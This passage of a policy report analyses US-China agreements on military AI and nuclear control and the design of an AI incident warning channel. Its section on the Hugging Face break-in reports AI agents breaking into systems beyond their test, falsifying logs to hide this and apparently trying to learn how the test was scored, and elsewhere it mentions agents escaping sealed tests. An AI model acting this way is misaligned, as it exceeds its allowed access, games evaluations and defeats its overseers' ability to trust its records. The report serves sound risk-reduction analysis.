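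It is hard to say how much the unofficial talks contributed. Qi writes that track 2 dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", but does not name a particular meeting or trace the 2024 wording to one. The official session in Geneva could also have helped. The unofficial talks probably made the sentence easier to agree on by showing each side what the other could accept, but the decision to publish it was political.

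Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the statement with reducing the fear that a major nuclear power might automate its launch decisions. Perhaps more importantly, the statement showed that the two rivals could agree on something in this area at all.

The commitment covers only the final decision to launch. Biden and Xi did not mention the systems that detect an attack, assess it or recommend a response. A president who approves a launch in two minutes, based on a false warning and a list of options ranked by software, still controls the decision. Qi argues that the real difficulty lies in these earlier steps, because AI is "embedded" at many points in complex systems of people and machines, and the choice is not simply whether a human or a computer orders a launch.

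US policy at the time went further than the 2024 statement. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review required human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" would cover warning and analysis. The 2024 statement could have included that word, but doing so would have required China to make a commitment about its warning systems, which it keeps secret.

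Biden and Xi did not define human control or provide any way to check it. Their statement did not bind Russia or cover conventional weapons, which would probably be used first in a war between the United States and China.

### The 2026 understanding on "major military actions"

The understanding that Bessent reported after the Shenzhen meeting would cover conventional weapons too. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes his CNBC interview from the day after the meeting. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later spoke of launching a "major military operation".

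These promises differ in scope. One covering "any military decisions" would include a ship's automatic gun that fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor can react, and neither navy is likely to give up such guns. A ban on launching a major operation without a person involved would require almost no change, since neither country has announced any plan to let software start a war. A promise covering "major military actions" could fall anywhere between the two. Udinmwen notes that neither government has explained what would count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

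China has not confirmed any of the three versions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, attributes the call to keep AI under human control to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. The Chinese government may accept Bessent's description, since it has long called for human control of military AI. But the United States would struggle to hold China to a statement that only an American official has made.

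| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Biden and Xi | Trump and Xi |
| Record | Each government's written summary | Bessent's remarks to CNBC |
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | All military decisions, or only major ones |
| Role of humans | Control | Involvement |
| Chinese wording | Matches the American on nuclear use | General call for human control of AI |
| Way to check | None | None |

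"Involvement" is also weaker than "control". An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a computer's list is involved in every strike but may control few of them. Existing US rules are no stricter. A Defense Department directive that Qi cites requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the department to decide what is appropriate. Bessent's broadest version would therefore have gone beyond US policy, which is a reason to doubt that he meant it literally.

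Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He wants clear limits that reserve some decisions for people, but said experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators would have little basis for choosing which decisions to reserve. The two sides could start developing them without disclosing anything about their own weapons.

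### "A constructive relationship of strategic stability"

Trump and Xi adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" in May 2026, but most of what Chinese officials mean by it has little to do with nuclear forces. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Foreign Minister Wang Yi's explanation that the relationship should rest mainly on cooperation, keep competition moderate, keep differences manageable and hold out the promise of peace. Only the last of these four parts, under which the two sides should not allow conflict or war, comes close to the arms-control meaning. China Policy's *Constructive strategic stability explained* summarises the argument of Shen Yi of Fudan University, who extends the phrase to politics, economics, technology and global governance. In Shen's version, stability also requires the two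 countries to keep technological cooperation from breaking down.

A relationship can be stable in one sense but not the other. When the US Commerce Department tightened chip controls in November 2026, it disturbed stability in the Chinese sense, but had no immediate effect on either side's ability to retaliate. Conversely, if one government installed a warning system that mistook sunlight for missiles, it would threaten stability in the other sense even if trade were flourishing.

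In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Liu calls the phrase a "mutually useful ambiguity". Washington could present it as ordinary risk reduction and focus on sales of aircraft and farm goods, which Trump wanted before the midterm elections. The White House did not mention Taiwan in its account of the summit, so it could accept the phrase without appearing to concede anything on Taiwan.

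The wording itself was a large part of what Beijing wanted. Clarke (2026) describes the phrase as a *tífǎ*, an authoritative formula the Chinese Communist Party uses to set out its leaders' priorities. Wang tied it to respect for each side's "core interests", which for China include Taiwan, and "right to development", which Beijing could easily invoke against chip controls. According to Rust, Da Wei, who directs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has said that the United States had never before accepted a Chinese concept for the whole relationship.

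Nye, in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, is more pessimistic, arguing that Beijing can now describe a future tariff, export control or arms sale to Taiwan as an American breach of the agreed stability. Nye also reads the phrase as a downgrade, because China's earlier labels for the relationship, beginning with the "constructive strategic partnership" of 1997, promised partnership or cooperation. Wang's explanation somewhat weakens the second point, since he still put cooperation first. Rust points to a change in the other direction, noting that Chinese leaders used to reject competition as a description of the relationship but now accept it if it stays within limits.

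Rust thinks the phrase could still prepare the way for talks on reducing nuclear risk if the United States acts on it across its relationship with China. China would want Washington to accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither country can fully prevent the other from retaliating. This is close to the definition of strategic stability in arms control. Trump has accepted the phrase while pursuing Golden Dome, which undermines that older meaning because it is an attempt to escape mutual vulnerability.

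If the action plan the two sides promised in November has no separate heading for nuclear forces, AI will probably appear in it as a technology and trade issue.

### A declaration on nuclear war without AI

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin published a joint text after meeting in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which the Chinese government carries in full on its website, does not mention AI. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war.

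The three leaders reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They also committed to "maintaining strategic stability and international security". They did not define strategic stability, but because Russia took part, the term probably has its arms-control meaning. The American and Russian governments each published their own version. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found that the main difference was the order of the names.

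*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces the sentence on nuclear war to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine. The promised dialogue is newer, but it has no date, venue or agenda. Putin said afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

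Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of the same trip, yet the leaders left it out of the only joint text they issued on nuclear war. Perhaps Trump and Xi regarded it as a matter between the two of them, since Russia had not joined the 2024 statement. They could easily have copied the 2024 sentence into the declaration, which would have extended it to Russia, the country with the world's largest nuclear arsenal. The dialogue on nuclear risks is broad enough that it could still take up AI in warning systems if someone proposed it.

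### Inside nuclear talks or in a separate channel?

The United States and China could put AI on the agenda of nuclear talks or discuss it separately, as they do now.

The dangers themselves are a reason to discuss military AI in nuclear talks. How much an AI system threatens a country's ability to retaliate depends on how many missiles that country has, where it keeps them and what defences they would face. Negotiators who discuss only the software cannot address those factors. Nuclear talks would also allow a bargain, such as limits on tracking missile submarines in return for more openness about new warheads. Qi proposes making military AI a core issue in bilateral security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons.

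But China has long resisted such talks, and its reasons remain. Chinese officials reject negotiations with the United States and Russia on cutting arsenals because their own is much smaller. They keep the numbers and locations of their weapons secret because secrecy once protected a vulnerable force. According to *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024), they also insist that China and the United States stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. If Beijing believes that it achieved this in May 2026, that reason should now matter less. Yet six months later China agreed only to a dialogue on risks, with no date set, and there was still no sign of talks on cuts.

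Talks on AI might be delayed for years if they had to wait for nuclear negotiations. In 2024 the two governments agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons only four months after China had suspended arms-control talks, which suggests that Beijing will discuss AI even when it refuses to discuss arms control.

A separate channel also has limits. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. Fudan University observes that Bessent's early emphasis on terrorists and criminals moved the subject away from direct military rivalry between the two governments. That made agreement easier, but it also let both governments avoid discussing how their own militaries use AI. Disputes over other issues could also disrupt a separate channel. Washington wants such arrangements to continue whatever else happens, but China has abandoned or ignored them in the past to protest American actions.

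Chatham House suggests a method that could work in either setting. One government would describe how it interprets one of the other's systems and what it fears the system could do, and the other would correct it. China could, for example, explain which kinds of surveillance make it doubt that its missiles would survive. Neither side would have to disclose how many warheads it has. The corrections would be hard to verify, and each side would have a motive to sound harmless, but even doubtful answers would show each side which systems worry the other.

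According to Rust, Chinese experts also consider risk reduction, as distinct from limits on weapons, the most likely kind of arms control with the United States. This leaves room for an agreement on AI that does not limit the size of either arsenal.

A separate channel is the better place to start because both governments have already consented to it and it could deal with false warnings and short decision times. The two sides could agree there that a person must check any AI-generated warning against independent evidence, which would extend the 2024 commitment from the launch decision to the information behind it. But the threat to nuclear forces themselves depends on submarines, mobile missiles and missile defences, which the two governments will have to discuss in nuclear talks, if at all.

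## How would a US-China warning channel for AI incidents work?

The September texts did not settle how the incident channel would work. Bessent added in November that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models, but a week later the details were still missing, including what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

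*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats a US-China warning channel as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. Its most important use would be to keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, "it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that no deliberate attack was under way (quoted in The Straits Times). He called a hotline a step in the right direction, but argued that the two countries still lack shared criteria for sending a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one.

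### From detection to response

Most warnings would have to start with a company, but the two governments did not mention companies in their September texts. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules that make large developers report serious incidents. Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that some of the year's intrusions by AI models became known only because the companies reported them themselves, sometimes months later. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it normally gives them 15 days, and the reports go to the state's emergency office.

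China added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan in 2025, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the US think tank IAPS consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries. They would open the channel anyway, because mature reporting systems may take too long to build. Until then, officials can pass on only what companies choose to tell them.

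Someone then has to decide whether the event is serious enough to report. Neither government has named that person or published a threshold. The job requires technical knowledge and the authority to tell a rival about a domestic failure, and few offices have both. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that if leaders endorse cooperation but lack agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up, they will get "a channel rather than a process". Bessent and He Lifeng are also the chief trade negotiators, so their staff might hold back an embarrassing warning until a round of tariff talks was over.

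Each country needs an office to send and receive warnings. For the US, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models. Their Chinese counterparts would be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. CAISI already has testing agreements with the big US laboratories, and the State Department runs the American end of a nuclear notification line. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels are especially likely to disrupt military contacts.

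A civilian office would struggle to handle some military accidents, however. In a scenario from Lawfare, a US publication on security and law, an American autonomous system loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China's that whatever the system does next is unintended. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The Chinese text of September promised a memorandum on military crisis communication, but neither government has said whether the memorandum will cover AI.

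The office that receives a warning must be able to quickly reach the country's engineers, who have to compare it with their own network records. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. A warning about an AI incident would fail in the same way if it stayed in a foreign ministry while a power company was dealing with an intruder in its network.

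The governments have not agreed on what to do after that. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and leave disputes about blame to other diplomats. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would add a rule that news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. In lesser cases, the sender could shut its system down, and the recipient could disconnect the affected computers and hold off on retaliation while it investigates.

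### What counts as an incident

Any definition will produce some unnecessary warnings and miss some dangerous events. The four likeliest triggers go wrong in different ways.

| Trigger | Likely false alarms | Likely silences |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen model | Leaks of old or weak models; copying of a model's outputs | Thefts nobody notices; thefts in which the other government is the suspect |
| An intrusion by AI agents | Brief and harmless entries; ordinary hackers using AI tools | Intrusions that nobody traces to AI; operations by intelligence agencies |
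| Weapons-related misuse | Students, scientists and novelists asking alarming questions | Open-weight models on private computers; plots known only from secret sources |
| A system out of control | Models that disobey instructions inside a sealed test | Systems that the developer wrongly believes it can still stop |

Theft is the trigger most likely to draw the channel into existing disputes. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models through their outputs, probably with "Chinese government awareness", and that China called the charge groundless. If such copying counted as theft, Washington could fill the channel with complaints. Elmgren and Koh would limit the trigger to theft by third parties, such as criminals.

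The governments would have to decide whether to send a warning as soon as an AI agent breaks into a system or only when an intrusion causes serious harm. Triolo expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger could produce many messages. Robert Trager of Oxford University wrote in Foreign Affairs in December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, China's Tencent and other developers have all found that their agents had hacked their own companies, outside businesses or governments. A threshold based on harm would produce few messages, but the warning would come after the hospital had shut down, when the victim's government might already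 have decided whom to blame.

Elmgren and Koh count an event as an incident only if an AI system malfunctions, is compromised, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and the result endangers life or property so much that it requires "an urgent large-scale response". Slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, do not count. This definition excludes most trivial cases, but officials often cannot tell in the first hour how large a response they will need. Elmgren and Koh would also have the offices exchange routine information, which suggests a workable compromise. Any entry into the other country's systems that nobody ordered could lead to a short written notice within a day, while only a threat of serious harm would justify waking someone up.

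*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a study of escalation rules, concludes that a threshold fails if the definitions or data behind it are missing. For example, it might lack a clustering rule, which determines whether 700 agents attacking one company count as one incident or 700. The study recommends working through real cases and choosing measurable proxies in advance. For AI agents, these could include how many organisations they entered and how long the developer took to stop them.

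Bessent spoke of each side's own models, but in another of the Lawfare scenarios, China learns that a system built in a third country is gathering resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing might have only minutes to tell Washington. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that the system proposed in September could include warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world, a much broader scope than Bessent described.

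The other case is a government misled by its own AI. An AI-assisted US intelligence report misidentified a Chinese ship in the Middle East and said it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, according to an analysis in The National Interest summarised by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. US forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned that the information was wrong. If this account is right, the incident happened on 26 September, the day the two governments published their agreement on the channel. A definition limited to intrusions and runaway systems would not have covered it, because no agent had escaped or broken into anything.

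### The Hugging Face break-in and a harder case

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how an attack that no human ordered can look to its victim. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models entered the company's systems during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their test was scored. An outsider would have had little chance of guessing this motive from the intrusion itself, which resembled the work of a large, well-organised hacking team.

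The case caused no diplomatic crisis because both companies are American. But in June, another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a close US ally, so its government had little reason to suspect an American attack.

China would have more reason for suspicion. Suppose that agents from a US laboratory leave a test and enter the computers of a power company in Guangdong. Chinese engineers notice hundreds of coordinated intruders and cannot tell who sent them. A few hours later the American office sends this invented message:

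> Notice 1, 14:20 Beijing time. Since about 09:00 today, AI agents run by a US company have been inside a Guangdong power company's computers. No US government body ordered this. The agents were taking part in a test that did not include these computers. The company cut off their access at 13:50, but we have not confirmed that every agent has stopped. We attach the network addresses they used. We do not know what they read or changed. Please preserve your records. We will send Notice 2 by 16:20.

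The sender separates what it knows from what it doesn't, because early information will often be wrong and a confident denial that later proves false would discredit the next message too. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes Jiang's proposed hotline as a way to tell the other side whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The sender should be free to say that an operation is still under investigation for as long as that is true.

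Chinese officials would have good reasons to doubt the notice. A government that had ordered the attack could send the same text to buy time. American officials might also be unknowingly passing on false information, because the company could be hiding its mistakes or the agents could have altered the logs, as they did in July. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that governments may increasingly read system failures as hostile intent. The power company's own defences could also strike back automatically, and the Americans might mistake this for a Chinese attack.

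A notice should therefore change few minds unless it includes evidence that an attacker could not easily supply. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to send such a notice after 90% of accidents, and after 60% of attacks as a cover story. The notice then raises the probability of an accident only to 60%, or 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30). Next, their engineers confirm that the intruders stopped at 13:50 and find that the attached list contains addresses they had missed. If the officials would expect both findings after 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, the probability rises to 93%, or 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04). The figures are invented, but they illustrate the general principle that evidence is useful to the extent that an innocent sender is more likely than a guilty one to provide it.

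Several kinds of evidence would meet that standard. A cloud provider may hold log copies that the agents could not access. The laboratory could show the instructions it gave the agents and let an outside evaluator examine the test. Signs that the agents had also broken into American companies would be especially persuasive, since a government planning an attack on China would have little reason to hack its own firms.

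The two countries may also need each other's tools. When Hugging Face began its investigation, the American models it tried first refused to analyse the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It instead used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Investigators in both countries could run that model on the same records and compare results.

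If the agents reached military networks, officials would have less time to respond and more reason to be afraid. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves open the use of nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, which may include cyberattacks. Agents from a Chinese laboratory that strayed into an American command system could therefore set off a much more dangerous crisis than the one in Guangdong, and Beijing would be the government asking the other to believe its account.

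### Lessons from older lines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after urgent messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It carried text because both sides thought voice calls were more likely to cause misunderstanding. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to the aid of the Liberty, a US ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Without that message, Moscow would have seen warplanes heading toward the fighting and had to guess why. An AI channel should also carry written messages, and governments should use it to explain an alarming event before the other side has to interpret it.

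In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. A US-China agreement on AI incidents could usefully copy the word "unexplained", which lets a government send a warning before it knows the cause and without admitting fault.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow created in 1987, are the model people most often suggest for the AI channel. They operate around the clock and mostly exchange routine notices about arms control agreements in fixed formats. Staff who handle these messages every week know that the line works and who is at the other end. Al-Sayed adds that just designing the forms could push governments to think through the technical and organisational questions. But she sees a serious limit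 to the comparison, because the two governments owned the missiles they reported on, whereas private companies own frontier models and know most about what went wrong in an incident.

Accidents at civilian nuclear plants are closer to AI in this respect, because the plant operator learns the facts first. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, a Swedish power station detected the radiation before Moscow announced the accident. By September governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to promptly report the time, place and nature of any nuclear accident whose radiation could significantly affect another country, and to send updates. China and the United States both belong to it. The duty depends on cross-border harm rather than blame, which would suit AI incidents too. However, states may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and governments would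 probably demand a similar exemption for military and intelligence uses of AI. AI incidents are also easier to conceal, since any neighbour can measure radiation but an intrusion may go unnoticed for months.

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers to compare AI risk to disease. AI incident reporting, like outbreak reporting, has to start with people outside the foreign and defence ministries.

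US-China hotlines have the most discouraging record. The two countries announced a secure phone link between their presidents in 1998 and agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008, according to War on the Rocks. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the presidential line after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China also did not use the defence line when then US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Even when relations are good, setting up a call on the defence line requires 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow for incidents involving software that can act in seconds.

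In each case, the decision not to talk mattered more than the equipment. Chinese officials may have wanted to show anger, or they may have had no agreed position and nobody with permission to speak. A written notice would help with the second problem because it gives the recipient facts without requiring an immediate reply. The offices could acknowledge receipt automatically, so the sender would know the message had arrived even without a reply.

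Some contacts have lasted longer. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something from attending. Their conclusion supports frequent exchanges about small incidents.

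### Can the warnings be trusted, and will anyone send them?

A warning gives a rival useful information. In the Guangdong example, China would learn that a US laboratory could not contain its agents, and that those agents could break into a power company. It would also learn which of its own computers were vulnerable, but that information mostly helps it defend itself. The sender can reveal less by describing effects and network addresses while leaving out how the model works. The warning would still give the rival some useful information, especially if the agents used an unpatched flaw that also exists in American systems. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

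Deception is harder to deal with, because a government could describe a real attack as an accident or send a false warning that draws defenders to the wrong network. The recipient should therefore check every notice and never lower its defences because of one. Repeated honest notices about minor events would give a government a reputation for honesty that it would not want to lose. That restraint is weakest just before a war, when a single successful lie might be worth more to the government than keeping the channel.

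The most likely failure is that nobody sends a warning. The Straits Times reports that Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore considers the mechanism easily within reach but questions whether the two countries would use it effectively. A company has reasons to keep quiet about a failure, and a government may want to protect its leading firms. The best reason to send a warning is that the victim may find out anyway and assume the worst. This reason is strong for a conspicuous break-in at a power company, but much weaker for a stolen model or a quiet intrusion that the victim may never notice. For those incidents, a government would need a law requiring companies to report to it, and it could still decide not to tell its rival.

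Al-Sayed worries that a line between governments could also distract from the developers' responsibility. If diplomats calm every crisis, companies may feel less pressure to contain their agents. She considers such a channel pointless without state regulation of AI companies. That goes too far, since even a voluntary notice could have helped in Guangdong. But she is right that the channel would do nothing to prevent another escape.

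The governments could test their willingness to share information by starting with incidents that are already public. Experts told VOA that an initial exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would show that both sides were serious about keeping the channel open. Washington could send a notice about the Hugging Face break-in and Beijing could send one about Tencent's agents, each in the format it would use in an emergency. Neither would reveal much, and their engineers would find out whether they could understand each other's reports.

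## What should US-China talks cover, and who should be in the room?

A warning channel helps only after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin, a Chinese business outlet, that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Other scholars and former officials have proposed different agendas, and they disagree about whether the governments should exchange promises or only methods, and about which danger to discuss first.

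The US and Chinese governments have said little about their own plans. 聯合新聞網 reported in November that their teams had discussed topics and participants several times and had set the next session for the 27th. Neither government appears to have announced a result.

### Methods or promises?

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose the most modest agenda in their Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Technical experts from government agencies in both countries would meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a few risks. They would start with cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; and unreliable models that could cripple critical infrastructure, for instance by writing defective code. Neither side would make concessions in return for action by the other.

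MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Under this approach, each country adopts a safeguard because it finds it useful, whatever the other does. They see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example. In their account, Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce it, but each government already wanted to keep humans in control.

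Some former officials and analysts want the talks to go further. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, who served in the Biden administration and hopes for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development to some extent and American development modestly. Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines for issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals ask too much of governments that do not yet trust each other. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also rejects an arms-control approach for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate that way. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he prefers to discuss standards, principles and guidelines.

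The right agenda depends partly on why developers take risks. Comparing methods, as the modest agenda proposes, will help if a laboratory skips a test because its staff do not know how to run it well. But better methods will change little if the laboratory fears that a competitor would release a model first. In that case, it may need to know that its competitor has to run the test too.

The precedent that MacCarthy and Schonander cite also suggests that technical exchange works best when it serves an agreement. Their earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), notes that American and Soviet experts worked together on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection. That work mattered because the two governments had agreed to limits and needed to check them. Still, nobody can yet check limits on AI reliably, so comparing methods is a sensible use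 of the first year.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls out of the talks. They would also rule out pressure on China to restrict its open models, which Beijing would see as an attempt to hold back its companies. But they want experts to discuss how to secure open models, since nobody has solved the problem of users removing their safeguards.

They also exclude Chinese access to restricted American models. Anthropic has shared Mythos with about 150 organisations in 15 countries to help them strengthen their defences, but none is Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a request from a Chinese think tank. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a system's safety without access to it, which people in Washington easily take as a demand for American technology. Leaving the subject out avoids a quarrel, but Chinese experts would have to take American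 test results largely on trust.

### Which danger first?

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie commentary, Singer (2026) suggests that the talks begin with how to test models for extreme risks. Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them, but AI developers have few standard tests for models, which can also change after release. Singer thinks China is more ready for this conversation than it was in 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has since built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled Anthropic's.

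*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) puts loss of control first. Its authors, who work for three US organisations, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the AI Policy Network and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), made their case in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. Kelly presented a method adapted from intelligence work, in which analysts agree in advance on the signs that would precede a crisis and then watch for them. The two countries could draw up such a list together without revealing which signs they had already seen.

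The Asia Society analysts expect the talks to begin with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, and to reach loss of control only in the most optimistic case. Events since April have strengthened the argument for discussing loss of control sooner. When the IST delegation travelled, it was mostly a concern about future systems. Over the summer, agents from several developers broke into computers outside their tests. A runaway agent also gives its home country no advantage, so neither government has much reason to want the other to fail to contain one.

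Chinese scholars have proposed a wider agenda. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists loss of control, biosecurity, terrorism and deepfakes, but also unemployment, climate forecasting, peacekeeping and basic education. Sun is more cautious about military AI. Sun suggests that the two governments build on the 2024 nuclear statement, for instance by asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and that unofficial experts first discuss whether to extend it to other strategic weapons. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so experts would look for acceptable limits at each step of a nuclear decision.

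The wider agenda would let Beijing show poorer countries that the talks also concern the benefits of AI, which both September texts mention. But a joint project on flood forecasts would be much easier to finish than a reliable test for runaway agents, so officials who meet only every few months might settle for the forecasts.

### What could each side share?

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), an IAPS paper, describes two ways a conversation about safety can help a rival. It can spread knowledge of how to build more capable systems ("proliferation"). It can also reveal how capable a country's systems already are when its government wants to keep that secret ("unintended capabilities disclosure"). The paper is about unofficial talks, but officials face the same problem.

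Proliferation is hard to avoid because some safety techniques also make a model more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. This makes the model safer, but also better at following its owner's instructions, including instructions to write code for a cyberattack.

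Experts can reveal information about an AI model without describing it. If an American expert mentions that a laboratory has started testing for help with a particular kind of pathogen, Chinese listeners may conclude that its newest model can provide such help. Even if they are wrong, their false impression might be as harmful as a correct one. Guest and Williams are unsure whether such disclosures would make the two countries race harder, because mathematical models of technology races give conflicting results. In one of them, more openness increases the danger only when a small lead makes a country much more likely to get the new technology first.

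The table applies their distinction to five topics.

| Topic | Fairly safe to share | Could help a rival | Useful first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Which groups and abilities cause concern; rules on publishing research | How a laboratory protects its model weights | A common list of the abilities to keep from such groups |
| Weapons misuse | Which stages of making a weapon the tests cover | Test questions; specialist biological data; ways around safeguards | An agreed list of stages that both countries test |
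| Cyber defence | Flaws that already have fixes; ways to alert defenders | Unpatched flaws; secret test thresholds | A routine for reporting flaws in software both countries use |
| Loss of control | How to build sealed tests; public cases of escape | Weak points in a system still in use; ways to make agents more capable | A joint review of one public escape |
| Testing before release | Steps in a test; number of attempts; who reviews the result | Prompts that defeat safeguards; results for unreleased models | Separate tests of the same open model, then a comparison |

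The US and China both want to keep models from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals, but each suspects the other of stealing from its laboratories, so neither can safely explain how its companies guard their model weights. Guest and Williams suggest discussing subjects such as publication rules, where knowing the rule does not help anyone get around it.

Security does not help with open models, so the only chance to limit misuse is before release, when a developer can test the model and strengthen its safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. American experts could present that finding as a fault to fix without asking China to stop releasing open models.

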